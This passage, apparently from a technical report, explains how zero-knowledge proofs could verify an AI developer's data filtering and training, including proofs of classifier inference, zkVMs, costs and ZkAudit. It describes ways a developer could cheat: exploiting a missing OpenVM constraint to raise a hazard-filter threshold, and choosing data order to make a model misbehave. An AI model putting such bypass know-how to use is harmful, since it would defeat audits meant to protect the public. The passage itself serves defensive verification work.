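Rounding can ruin the softmax result if the prover applies the scale carelessly. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two raw scores, ln(1/2) and 0. Their exponentials are 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3/2, so softmax should return 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, their sum becomes 1,500, and the correct outputs are 333 and 667. Dividing each exponential by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1 instead. Dividing the sum by the scale first rounds 1.5 up to 2, which gives 250 and 500, both a quarter too low. Multiplying the exponentials by the scale a second time before dividing fixes the problem, since 500,000 /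 1,500 rounds to 333 and 1,000,000 / 1,500 rounds to 667.

The prover also subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. This doesn't change the proportions, and it keeps every exponential between 0 and 1. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, the prover shows that (c − a)(c − b) = 0, which means c equals one of them. It also shows that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. It repeats this along the list of scores.

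To prove a division, the prover supplies the answer and proves that it is right, which takes much less work than carrying out the division in constraints. The integer b is a/c rounded to the nearest integer if

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For the first proportion above, 1,001,500 = 3,000·333 + 2,500, and 2,500 is in the allowed range. An answer of 334 would require r to be −500, which is outside it. Square roots can be checked similarly. The rounded root of a is b if 4a is at least (2b − 1)² and less than (2b + 1)². For example, the rounded root of 10 is 3, because 40 lies between 25 and 49. Qu and colleagues check both operations this way, so each needs only one range check, whereas some earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of relations.

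The approximation of GELU starts from ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, then subtracts a polynomial correction that a threshold switches on or off. Values of the exponential come from a lookup table because no simple equation can verify them.

### Lookup arguments

The toy filter's range checks use one constraint per binary digit. A transformer needs so many range checks that this method takes a lot of computation. A lookup argument can instead check a long list of numbers at once against a table of allowed values, such as the integers from 0 to 65,535.

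One widely used lookup argument, LogUp, turns both lists into sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looks up 2, 3 and 2 again. It states how often it used each entry and proves that

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3)

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry was looked up. If the prover looked up 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 7), which no counts on the right can produce. As in the other protocols, the auditor checks the equation at a random point.

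The prover in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles much larger models and has to guard against a loophole in LogUp. If a cheating prover looks up the same false value, such as 7, p times, the fractions add up to p/(X − 7), which is zero modulo the prime p. Sable's p is only about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into 103 chunks, each with fewer than p lookups.

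A table can also represent a function, such as the exponential. Each row holds an input and its output, and the prover shows that its own pair matches a row. The prover merges the two numbers into one using a random multiplier, which prevents it from pairing an input with another row's output.

Lookup tables grow quickly with precision. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion. Many systems therefore split a large number into smaller pieces and look up each piece. For example, a system can check that a number fits in 32 bits by splitting it into four 8-bit digits and looking up each one in a 256-row table. Peng and colleagues describe a method that uses pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

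Peng and colleagues call zkLLM (2024) a milestone because it extended proofs of inference to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. One of its two main components, tlookup, is a lookup argument for tensors, the large arrays of numbers inside a neural network. It compresses many lookups into one argument and runs them in parallel on a GPU. The other component, zkAttn, handles attention and softmax by splitting the input of the exponential into digits. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, the prover can look up each digit separately and multiply the results, so two tables of 256 rows can replace one of 65,536.

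### Linking the layers

The prover must also show that it didn't change any numbers between layers. In the GKR protocol, which many of these systems use, the proof starts with a claim about the model's output and works backwards. Sumcheck turns this claim into a claim about one random point of the last layer's input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the prover repeats the process until it reaches the model's input.

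Rounding interrupts this chain, because a layer can't compute a rounded number with field operations alone. In zkGPT, the prover therefore commits to each rounded result. The same committed number serves as the output of one check and the input of the next, so the prover can't substitute a different number between them. The prover also no longer has to go through the layers in order. Qu and colleagues use this in a technique called circuit squeeze, which places the checks for many layers side by side and proves them together. Without it, processor threads waited for each other at every layer, and the full GPT-2 proof took 36.5 seconds instead of 21.8.

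The other main technique, constraint fusion, reduces the number of roundings. If a model divides 10 by 4 and then divides the result by 2, rounding each time, it gets 3 and then 2. The prover can instead divide by 8 once and round to 1, which needs only one range check and is closer to the exact answer of 1.25. Fusion removed nearly 30 percent of the roundings in attention and about half of those in GELU and normalisation. Without fusion, the proof took 33.2 seconds.

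The exponential in softmax limits fusion because its table accepts only integers. Fusing it with the search for the largest score would require a table with 2⁵¹² rows, one for every combination of 32 16-bit scores.

### Measured costs

The zkGPT proof is 101 kilobytes, and an auditor can check it in 0.35 seconds. The matrices it covers have 32 rows, which implies an input of only 32 tokens. Qu and colleagues describe zero knowledge as a property that masking polynomials can add to the protocol, so their measured times may not include the time that masking takes.

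*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) classifies zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. The paper's own system proves a model's entire answer. It proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer Google model family, without a significant loss of accuracy. Spreading the work over several machines raised the throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

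Two systems from late 2026, FlashProve and Sable, can prove the forward passes of far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge and hides the model's weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge. The table compares both with zkGPT and zkLLM, using Solberg's figures for zkLLM and FlashProve. FlashProve's model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.2 billion for each token.

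| System | Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Processor | Proving time | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | 153 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | 32 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 88 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s | 6,600 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 2,700 |
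| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 253 s | 3,900 |

Solberg finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU and part from leaving out zero knowledge. FlashProve includes zero knowledge and achieves a similar rate, though with shorter inputs.

Sable's proving overhead is 41× to 50× relative to Solberg's own software for running the same integer model, and about 90× relative to a faster standard system. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71× to 93×. These overheads are thousands of times lower than the one Setty and Thaler gave for zkVMs.

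The faster systems have larger proofs. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, while a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes.

Sable also loses more accuracy than zkGPT. It uses 31-bit field elements, which GPUs multiply quickly, whereas zkGPT's have about 254 bits. In a small field, the prover has to keep intermediate numbers small or they wrap around the prime, so Sable uses 8-bit inputs for its matrix products. With Sable, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B rose by 8.3 percent, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 83.2 to 81.8 percent.

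An error of this kind could change a hazard filter's decisions. Using an earlier calibration for two of the three models tested, Solberg found that the gap between a model's two highest raw scores on MMLU was off by about 2 in the integer versions. The Deep Ignorance filter also depends on a gap between two raw scores. A document passes only if its raw score for "hazardous" is at least 4.55 below its raw score for "harmless". If the gap shifted by up to 2, a document at the threshold of 1.05 percent could receive any score from 0.1 to 7 percent. A classifier may be more or less sensitive to this error than the models Solberg tested, so the developer would have to test it.

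However, the developer can define the filter as the integer classifier and measure how well it performs on labelled documents, so it doesn't need to reproduce the original classifier. A company that sells access to a model has less freedom because, as Song points out, the integer model in the proof differs from the floating-point model it serves to customers.

### One score for a whole document

A chatbot generates an answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the previous ones. Proving a separate forward pass for every token would take a great deal of computation. Gailly and colleagues instead wait until the answer is finished, then prove a single pass over the prompt and answer together. This pass produces a prediction at every position, and the prover shows that each token in the answer matches the prediction made at the position before it.

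An encoder such as ModernBERT needs only one forward pass, and the proof doesn't have to cover choosing each next token or scoring every word in the vocabulary. FlashProve's default proof is similar in that it processes a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next one.

Full attention takes more work in an encoder than in a chatbot's model, where a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Encoder tokens can also draw on later ones, which gives about twice as many scores to put through softmax. In most of ModernBERT's layers, tokens draw only on nearby tokens, which partly offsets the extra work. Solberg expects that this restriction would remove most of the attention scores from a proof.

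These differences affect speed comparisons. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work, but they probably count generated tokens, with one token per zkGPT proof. A classifier generates no tokens, so tokens read is a better measure. By that measure, zkGPT handles about 88 tokens per minute, and DeepProve may be closer to twice as fast on GPT-2.

A developer with millions of documents can share some of the work between them. It commits to the classifier's weights only once, which took 986 seconds for zkLLM's largest model and should be far quicker for a classifier with 395 million parameters. The developer can also stack the tokens of many documents into one tall matrix. In the worked example, the auditor needed only one value of the weight matrix, B(4, 3), and would still need only one if A had a row for every token in a thousand documents.

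Solberg found that proving a batch of four 4,096-token sequences took 2.74 times as long as proving one, which reduced the cost per sequence from 6.4 to 4.4 cents. Part of the saving comes from sharing the weights and part from using the GPU more fully. Batching may help even more with short web pages, because many small steps in a proof take the same time however little data they handle. The sequences should stay separate, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens took 57 percent longer to prove than the four shorter ones. Memory limits the size of a batch. Eight sequences of 4,096 tokens were too many for Sable's 96-gigabyte GPU, though a small classifier would leave room for more.

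Solberg's measurements can be used to roughly estimate the cost of proving the Deep Ignorance classifier's work on about 88 billion tokens of pretraining text. At Sable's best rate for Qwen2.5-32B, this would take about 4,600 GPU-hours. Smaller models tend to take more time per parameter, because the number of intermediate values shrinks more slowly than the number of weights. At Sable's worst rate, for a model that uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, it would take about 60,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proofs would cost roughly $12,000 to $150,000, before adding zero knowledge. Even the upper figure is far below the $3.6 million estimated earlier for the blocklist's string proofs. With current systems, the blocklist may therefore cost more to prove than the neural network, although the $3.6 million estimate came from an older design running on ordinary processors.

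Storing and checking the proofs could also become a problem. Sable's proof for a batch of four sequences is 239 mebibytes, so at that size the proofs for 88 billion tokens would take up more than a petabyte. A smaller classifier would have smaller proofs, but the developer would probably still want to combine them through recursive composition. So far only one part of this exists, Solberg's proof of the hashing that Sable's verifier performs, which would add about 6 percent to the proving time for 4,096 tokens.

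Hiding the weights can limit how many times the developer can reuse a commitment. FlashProve's commitment works for at most 688,127 batches, or about 17 billion tokens at the batch size in the table, so the developer would have to renew it several times for this corpus. If the classifier is public, the developer can use a plain commitment with no such limit, and the auditor can recompute it from the published weights.

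A proof for a hazard filter must also hide the document from the auditor while showing that it came from the committed corpus. zkGPT makes the input vectors public, which is acceptable for a chatbot because the customer checking the answer already knows the prompt. Lookup arguments can show that each token has the right vector, because the vectors come from a fixed table. The developer must also prove that it split the document's text into tokens correctly, a step done by ordinary software rather than a neural network.

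## Proving arbitrary preprocessing code with a zkVM

Tokenisers and most of the other programs that turn a web crawl into training data are ordinary code made of loops, branches and table lookups. A zkVM's designers write one set of constraints for a simple processor, and a developer can then prove the execution of any program that runs on that processor, without designing a circuit for each program or redesigning it whenever the code changes.

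### How a zkVM proves a program

The developer first compiles the program for the zkVM's processor. RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt all use RISC-V, an open instruction set that ordinary compilers support, so the developer can write in Rust and reuse existing libraries. The zkVM then runs the program and records an execution trace. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as a table of the contents of memory and the registers (the processor's small working stores), with one row per instruction. The unit of trace length is the cycle, and most instructions take one cycle.

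The constraints have to show that each row follows from the one before. This is awkward because a processor's arithmetic differs from a field's. A 32-bit register wraps around at 2³², while a field wraps around at its prime. An 8-bit register shows the problem with smaller numbers. It holds values up to 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44. The constraint for addition is

a + b = c + 256·k, where k is 0 or 1

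In this case, 300 = 44 + 256·1. The prover must also show that c fits into one byte. Otherwise, it could claim that c is 300 and k is 0. RISC Zero and SP1 use equations like this for each instruction, while Jolt relies mainly on lookup arguments.

Memory needs a separate argument because a program may read a value that it wrote a million steps earlier. The prover keeps two lists of entries in the form (address, value, time). At each access, it adds the value the program found, with the time of the previous access, to the "found" list, and the value the program left, with the current time, to the "left" list. Suppose address 8 holds 5 at the start, and the program changes it to 7 at step 3 and reads it at step 9. The "left" list contains (8, 5, 0) for the starting value, then (8, 7, 3) and (8, 7, 9). The "found" list contains (8, 5, 0), (8, 7, 3) and, from a final check of memory when the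 program ends, (8, 7, 9), so the lists match. If the prover claimed that the program read a 6 at step 9, the "found" list would contain (8, 6, 3), which is not in the "left" list. The prover shows that the lists match by comparing them at a random point, much as in a lookup argument, and also shows that the times always increase.

A zkVM has to split long traces into segments. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes doing this for programs of up to a billion instructions. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* assumes segments of 2²⁰ (about a million) cycles. Many GPUs can prove segments at the same time, and the state of the machine at the end of one segment has to match the state at the start of the next. The zkVM then combines the proofs in a tree by proving that it checked each group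 of segment proofs, then proving that it checked each group of the resulting proofs, and so on until one proof is left. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this final proof is about 200 kilobytes, however long the program ran.

### Precompiles and supplied answers

Some operations take so many instructions that zkVM designers build separate circuits for them, called precompiles. The usual example is SHA-256, a standard hash function that takes thousands of instructions per 64-byte block. A data pipeline needs hashing to connect every document to the Merkle root. The choice of hash function matters even with a precompile. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 7,500 constraints per block for SHA-256 and about 75 per step for a hash designed for field arithmetic.

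As with division in a transformer proof, the developer can also supply an answer and prove only that it is right. The host (the developer's ordinary computer) works out the answer without adding constraints, and the guest (the program inside the zkVM) checks it. For example, sorting a billion items takes about 30 comparisons per item, but checking that a list is in order takes only one per item. The guest must also check that the sorted list has the same items as the original, because a dishonest host could leave some out.

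### Steps that handle one document at a time

Tokenisation suits a zkVM well. Many tokenisers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a fixed list, until no listed pair is left. The guest can run this procedure directly, but the text used for training allows a shortcut. The host supplies the tokens, and the guest looks up the string for each one and checks that the strings join to form the document that passed the filter. This doesn't prove that the tokeniser would have chosen those tokens, since "virus" could be one token or split into "vir" and "us", but a claim about hazardous text is unaffected because the words are the same. The guest does have to run the full tokeniser on text that goes into the classifier, because a developer could otherwise search for an unusual split that lowers a document's score.

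Simple language detectors count short sequences of letters and compare the counts with those typical of each language. This takes only additions and table lookups, so it also suits a zkVM. A developer with an English blocklist may need to prove that it ran a language detector, because a laboratory protocol in German would contain few of the listed terms.

A zkVM is suited to removing only some kinds of personal data. Email addresses and phone numbers follow patterns, so the developer can prove that the final text contains no match, as with the blocklist, without proving the removal itself. Names are less suitable because they are hard to describe with a pattern, and the tools that find them are often neural networks.

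A zkVM can prove that text was extracted correctly from a web page, but this takes many cycles because the guest program has to read all the markup, which can be many times longer than the text. Scanned documents take even more cycles, since reading them usually requires a neural network. For a hazard claim, the developer can leave extraction out of the proof, because the filter and the training run both use the extracted text. The developer would need to prove extraction for a claim about the original pages, such as that every page with a certain copyright notice was dropped.

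### Deduplication

Deduplication is harder because it concerns the whole corpus. Two identical documents would each pass every test described so far, so proofs about individual documents cannot show that the corpus contains only one of them. Comparing all pairs is also impractical, because a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

Sorting solves the problem for exact duplicates. The host sorts the documents by hash, and the guest checks that each hash is larger than the previous one. Identical documents have equal hashes, so they would end up next to each other and fail the check. The guest cannot use the hashes in the Merkle tree for this, because the developer added a secret random string to each document, which gives identical documents different hashes. It has to compute a second hash without the random string and keep it private. If the developer also arranges the Merkle tree in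 the sorted order, the guest can go through the tree once from left to right and needs no separate check that the list is complete.

At about 50 cycles per comparison, a billion documents would take about 50 billion cycles, plus the hashing. Boundless, a marketplace where independent operators sell zkVM proofs, has produced single proofs covering that many cycles.

Fuzzy deduplication removes documents that are nearly the same. A common method is MinHash, which treats a document as a set of short word sequences. The similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two documents have the same smallest result is J. With 128 hash functions, each document gets 128 such numbers, which the program can divide into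 16 bands of eight. Two documents match if they agree on a whole band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

This is about 95 percent for documents with a similarity of 0.8 and 6 percent for documents with a similarity of 0.5.

The developer can prove that no two retained documents match by sorting them once for each band and checking that no neighbours are equal, just as for exact duplicates. But this rule is stricter than the one in pipelines that compare matching documents more closely and keep both if they differ enough. Computing the 128 numbers would also take many cycles, about 1.3 million for a 1,000-word document at about ten cycles per hash.

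Proving a hazard claim does not require proving deduplication, because if a document passes the filter, its copies would too. A deduplication proof would be useful to a developer that removes duplicates to reduce memorisation, as Reflection does, and wants to show that it did so.

### Speed and price

BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) compares three zkVMs on a single H100 GPU. Airbender, made by the blockchain company ZKsync, proved 21.8 million cycles per second, while SP1 Turbo proved 3.45 million and RISC Zero 1.1 million. These figures appear to come from ZKsync's own test, which used a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The Ethereum Foundation warns that many public claims about zkVM speed are based on such toy programs.

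Blocks of Ethereum transactions are a more realistic test. According to BlockEden.xyz, Airbender proves a block in about 35 seconds on one H100, or 17 seconds without recursion, so combining the proofs takes about as long as making them. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a newer version of SP1 proves most blocks in under 12 seconds. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM 'SP1 Hypercube,' claims real-time Ethereum proving* says that each block takes over 600 million cycles. Proving 600 million cycles in 12 seconds would require each of the 16 GPUs to prove about 3 million cycles per second.

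GPUs also make proving text processing much faster. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (Watanabe and Uchikoshi, 2025) reports proving times for a small program that parses a file of answers, joins strings, hashes them and adds up a score. RISC Zero took 68 seconds on 16 virtual processors and 1.45 seconds on an A100 GPU.

Boundless reports a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles. An ordinary processor core runs about 3 billion instructions per second and costs perhaps four cents an hour to rent, so proving a program at this price costs roughly 10,000 times as much as running it. A developer working alone might not match this price. At RISC Zero's speed in the BlockEden.xyz comparison, proving a billion cycles takes 15 minutes on an H100, which costs about $0.63 at $2.50 an hour. Operators on the marketplace may have faster software or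 cheaper GPUs, or may accept low fees because they also earn tokens. A developer with a confidential corpus could not use such a marketplace, because whoever produces the proof sees the documents.

The developer can reduce the number of cycles by compiling the program differently. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) found that standard compiler optimisation cut proving time by about half on average, but some optimisations slowed proving. For example, compilers often replace a division with several simpler instructions. This made one test program 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor but 40 percent slower to prove in RISC Zero, because a division there takes about as much work to prove as any other instruction. The zkVMs tested also run everything on a single thread, so a tokeniser that gets its speed from parallel instructions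 loses that advantage.

The table below estimates the cycles needed to tokenise a document of 1,000 words, or about 6,000 bytes, and check it against a blocklist. The per-byte figures are assumptions for efficient code, and a slower tokeniser could take several times as many cycles. The row for memory pages covers loading the vocabulary and the automaton. According to Gassmann and colleagues, RISC Zero takes about 1,130 cycles for each one-kilobyte page, and it has to load pages again in every segment that uses them.

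| Work | Assumption | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | 100 cycles per byte | 600,000 |
| Searching for blocklist terms | 20 cycles per byte | 120,000 |
| Hashing the document | 94 blocks, 100 cycles each with a precompile | about 10,000 |
| Loading memory pages | 240 pages, 1,130 cycles each | about 270,000 |
| Total | | about 1 million |

A billion such documents would take 10¹⁵ cycles. At the Boundless price, the proofs would cost $40,000 and use the network's full stated capacity of 400 trillion cycles a day for two and a half days. On the developer's own H100s, they would take about 12,700 GPU-hours at Airbender's speed, before recursion, or about 250,000 at RISC Zero's. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost between $32,000 and $630,000.

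These documents add up to six terabytes, three times as much text as the Deep Ignorance pretraining corpus. Scaled down to that corpus, the cost of proving the blocklist would be about $11,000 to $210,000, far below the $3.6 million estimated earlier from the virus-scanning system and close to the $12,000 to $150,000 estimated for the classifier. The blocklist is therefore probably not much more expensive to prove than the neural network, contrary to the estimate from the older design.

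### Neural networks inside a zkVM

A developer could in principle compile the classifier for a zkVM as well and prove the whole filter as one program. But the zkVM's processor has no floating-point instructions, so the compiler replaces each floating-point operation with a routine that unpacks the numbers, aligns them, calculates, rounds and repacks the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at about 1,000 cycles for one multiplication and addition.

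ModernBERT-Large performs about 395 million of these for each token, which comes to 395 billion cycles. Proving one token would take an H100 five hours at Airbender's speed, or cost $16 at the Boundless price. Proving the 88 billion tokens in the Deep Ignorance estimate would cost $1.4 trillion.

Converting the model to integers would reduce the cost, but only to around $10 billion, because each multiplication and addition might still take five to ten cycles, including the instructions that fetch the numbers. A zkVM has to prove every multiplication separately, whereas the sumcheck protocol proves a whole matrix product at once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose adding floating-point precompiles, but for a filter it is simpler to prove the tokeniser and the blocklist in a zkVM and the classifier with a specialised system. Both proofs have to refer to the same committed tokens, or the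 developer could tokenise one document and classify another.

### What the auditor has to trust

A zkVM proof shows that a particular compiled program ran, and a hash identifies that program. The auditor has to read the source code, compile it with a compiler they trust, and check that the hash matches. If the program has a mistake, such as a parser that skips part of some pages, the proof will still verify even though the output is wrong.

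Compiler settings can expose faults in the zkVM itself. While testing different settings, Gassmann and colleagues found that SP1 had stopped partway through a program without reporting an error, which made the program appear to need 59 percent fewer cycles. The proof still passed verification. If this happened to a filter, documents later in the batch would go unchecked. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

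The constraints can also be incomplete. Wen and colleagues describe an example in the zkVM OpenVM. Some RISC-V instructions contain a 12-bit constant, which OpenVM split into two bytes. The number 4,095 becomes 255 and 15, because 255 + 15·256 = 4,095. The second byte holds only four bits of the constant, so it should be below 16, but OpenVM had no constraint to enforce this. A dishonest prover could replace the 15 with 31 and run the instruction with 8,191 instead. In the toy filter, the threshold of 19 would become the bytes 19 and 0. Changing the 0 to 16 could raise the threshold to 4,115, and every document would pass.

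Bugs like this are common. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs from six zkVMs, and 28 of them were missing or weak constraints that could allow a forged proof. The other nine made the zkVM crash or compute a wrong result, which could prevent an honest developer from proving a correct run. They also built a tool that alters trace values at points where mistakes are likely and tests whether the zkVM still accepts the proof. It found 14 new bugs in RISC Zero, OpenVM, Pico and Nexus, which the maintainers have fixed. The developers of three of these zkVMs had independently made the same mistake, which allowed a program to overwrite a register that must always be zero.

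The tool found all known bugs in Jolt, Nexus and OpenVM, but only two of nine in SP1 and one of five in RISC Zero. A zkVM can therefore pass this test and still have serious bugs. zkSecurity, a security firm, has separately reported seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, though these affect honest provers and do not allow forgeries.

A forged proof looks exactly like a valid one. On a blockchain, someone may eventually notice missing money, but a forged filter proof might leave no visible sign. An auditor could ask for proofs from two different zkVMs, so that a cheating developer would need to exploit a bug in each. This would roughly double the computation needed for proving, which may be acceptable for text processing. The Ethereum Foundation has asked zkVM teams to explain in writing, by 1 December 2026, why a valid final proof implies a correct run of the program.

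Even a zkVM without bugs relies on cryptographic assumptions. RISC Zero and SP1 produce STARKs, which are proofs built mainly from hash functions. The auditor has to assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and that a prover cannot cheat by exploiting the hashes that replace the auditor's random choices. Lavin and colleagues note that STARKs need no secret parameters and should withstand quantum computers. Both zkVMs can also convert a STARK into a smaller proof of an older type that lacks these advantages. Blockchains need the smaller proofs, but an auditor could accept the STARK if it is zero-knowledge, which not all STARKs are.

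Starknet, which develops competing proof systems, lists RISC Zero at 96 bits of security and SP1 and OpenVM at 100 bits. At 96 bits, a forger would need about 2⁹⁶ attempts. If someone breaks a proof system or finds a bug in a zkVM, the developer can prove the same statements again with a different system, as long as it has kept the documents and the hash function behind the Merkle root is still secure.

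## ZkAudit and audits of a committed dataset

Proofs about the blocklist, the tokeniser and the classifier apply to documents that the developer has committed to, but don't show that the developer trained its model on them. ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early system that covers both the data and the training. In the first phase, the developer commits to a dataset and to the final weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. This proves the corpus and chain statements. In the second phase, the developer can prove the result of any calculation that an auditor requests on the same data, which can prove the filter statement. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and a film recommender, but not on language models.

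### Training first, questions later

In the first phase, the developer publishes a commitment to every training item and sorts the commitments by value. It then uses random bits from a public source to decide the order in which training visits the items. For each batch, it proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Layers that stay fixed during training need only a forward-pass proof. The initial weights are either random or those of a public model. At the end, the developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

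The data order has to be random because a dishonest developer who chose it could make the model misbehave on specific inputs without changing any of the data. If no public source of randomness is available, the developer can derive the order from the root of a Merkle tree over the commitments. This is weaker, because the developer could change the secret random strings in its commitments, compute a new root, and repeat until it gets an order it likes. The developer can't do this if the order is derived from random bits that someone else releases after the developer publishes its commitments.

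In the second phase, the auditor sends a function F, and the developer publishes F(data, weights) with a proof. This proof also covers the hashing of the data and weights, so the developer can't substitute a different dataset or model. Anyone can check the proof later without the developer's help.

Multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, could also keep the data private. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a version secure against cheating participants could require up to five petabytes of communication to train an eight-layer image network.

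### Rounding in a gradient step

Some earlier systems for proving inference used 8-bit integers and rounded every division down. Rounding down lowers accuracy even in inference. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, rounding to the nearest integer instead raised the accuracy of three small networks by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

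Training needs even more precision because many weight updates are smaller than the rounding unit. For example, at a scale of 1,000, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.08 become the integers 10 and 80. Their product is 800, which the prover must divide by 1,000 to restore the scale. Rounding the resulting 0.8 down gives 0, so the weight doesn't change. If this happens at every step, the weight never changes. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 1, so the weight changes by 0.001 instead of the exact 0.0008.

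To prove that b is a/c rounded down, the prover shows that a = b·c + r, with a remainder r of at least 0 and less than c. Rounding to the nearest integer is the same as adding one half and then rounding down. Since a/c + 1/2 equals (2a + c)/2c, the constraint becomes

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

The same constraint also verifies the divisions in softmax. In the example, a is 800 and c is 1,000, so the left side is 2,600. The correct answer, b = 1, leaves a remainder of 600, which is in the allowed range. An answer of 0 would leave a remainder of 2,600, and an answer of 2 would leave 2,600 − 4,000 = −1,400. Both remainders are outside the range, so the auditor would reject either answer.

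Better rounding doesn't preserve the smallest updates. A gradient of 0.04 gives an update of 0.4 units, which still rounds to 0. The developer then needs a larger scale factor, which makes ZkAudit's lookup tables larger and proving slower. The table shows how long it takes to prove one gradient step on a single image with MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters.

| Scale factor | Proving time |
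|---|---|
| 4,096 | 47.5 s |
| 8,192 | 87.8 s |
| 16,384 | 167.0 s |
| 32,768 | 328.3 s |

At every scale, the proof is about 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check.

With the largest scale factor, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary floating-point training. The fixed-point models scored 38.5 percent on skin diseases (compared with 39.0 percent for floating-point), 79.7 percent on flowers (80.4) and 49.8 percent on cars (50.4). They ran this training in full but only estimated the cost of proving it. The lowest estimate for a model within one point of floating-point accuracy was $282.

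These speeds are now mostly outdated. Sable takes a similar time to prove a forward pass of a model with about 9,000 times as many parameters, although that time doesn't include proving the backward pass or making the proof zero-knowledge.

### Ten cents an image

One audit tests for copyright infringement. A neural network computes a list of features for each training image, and the developer proves that these differ sufficiently from the features of the copyright holder's image. For the 1,020 training images in the flowers-102 dataset, the audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. This appears to exclude the cost of the proof of training.

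At 10 cents each, auditing a billion documents would cost $100 million. It would take about 9,000 years on one of the cloud machines that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used, which cost $1.286 an hour.

A text audit could cost far more or far less than this. A document usually takes much more computation than an image. MobileNet v2 performs about 300 million multiplications on a full-resolution image. Documents escalated by the Deep Ignorance blocklist average roughly 2,500 tokens, so ModernBERT-Large performs about a trillion multiplications on each, over 3,000 times as many. At ZkAudit's price per multiplication, one such document would cost more than $300.

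Proof systems, however, have become much cheaper. The earlier estimate of $12,000 to $150,000 for proving the classifier's work on that corpus comes to less than half a cent per escalated document, excluding the added cost of zero knowledge. Most documents also don't need a proof of neural network inference.

### A hazard filter as the audit function

The Deep Ignorance filter fits the role of F easily. It doesn't use the model's weights, so the function depends only on the data:

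F(data) = the number of documents d with c(d) ≥ 2 and max s(dᵢ) > 0.0105

As before, c(d) is the number of blocklist terms in the document and s(dᵢ) is the classifier's score on a chunk. The developer has to prove that F is 0. It can split the corpus into batches, prove a count for each, and prove that the counts add up to 0.

The developer and the auditor need to agree on which functions the auditor may request. A single count reveals little, but an auditor with unlimited queries could test for one web page after another. F could even output the whole dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer may refuse to take part in such an audit.

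The auditor can choose F after the developer has committed to the data, so it can also use a filter that the developer has never seen. If the auditor keeps this filter secret until the commitments are public, the developer can't reword hazardous documents to get them past it. However, two classifiers rarely agree on every document, so an honest developer would probably fail a test that allowed no flagged documents. The auditor would have to decide how many are acceptable.

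An auditor who only wants an estimate can use a random sample. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did this to test whether a recommender was suppressing a particular film. They estimated the film's rank among all films to within 5 percentage points from 600 samples, for $0.42, and to within 1 point from 14,979 samples, for $10.59. Under the bound they used, these sample sizes give 90 percent confidence regardless of the dataset's size. About 15,000 documents would therefore be enough to estimate, to within 1 point, the share of a corpus that the auditor's classifier flags. But a sample could easily miss rare hazardous documents.

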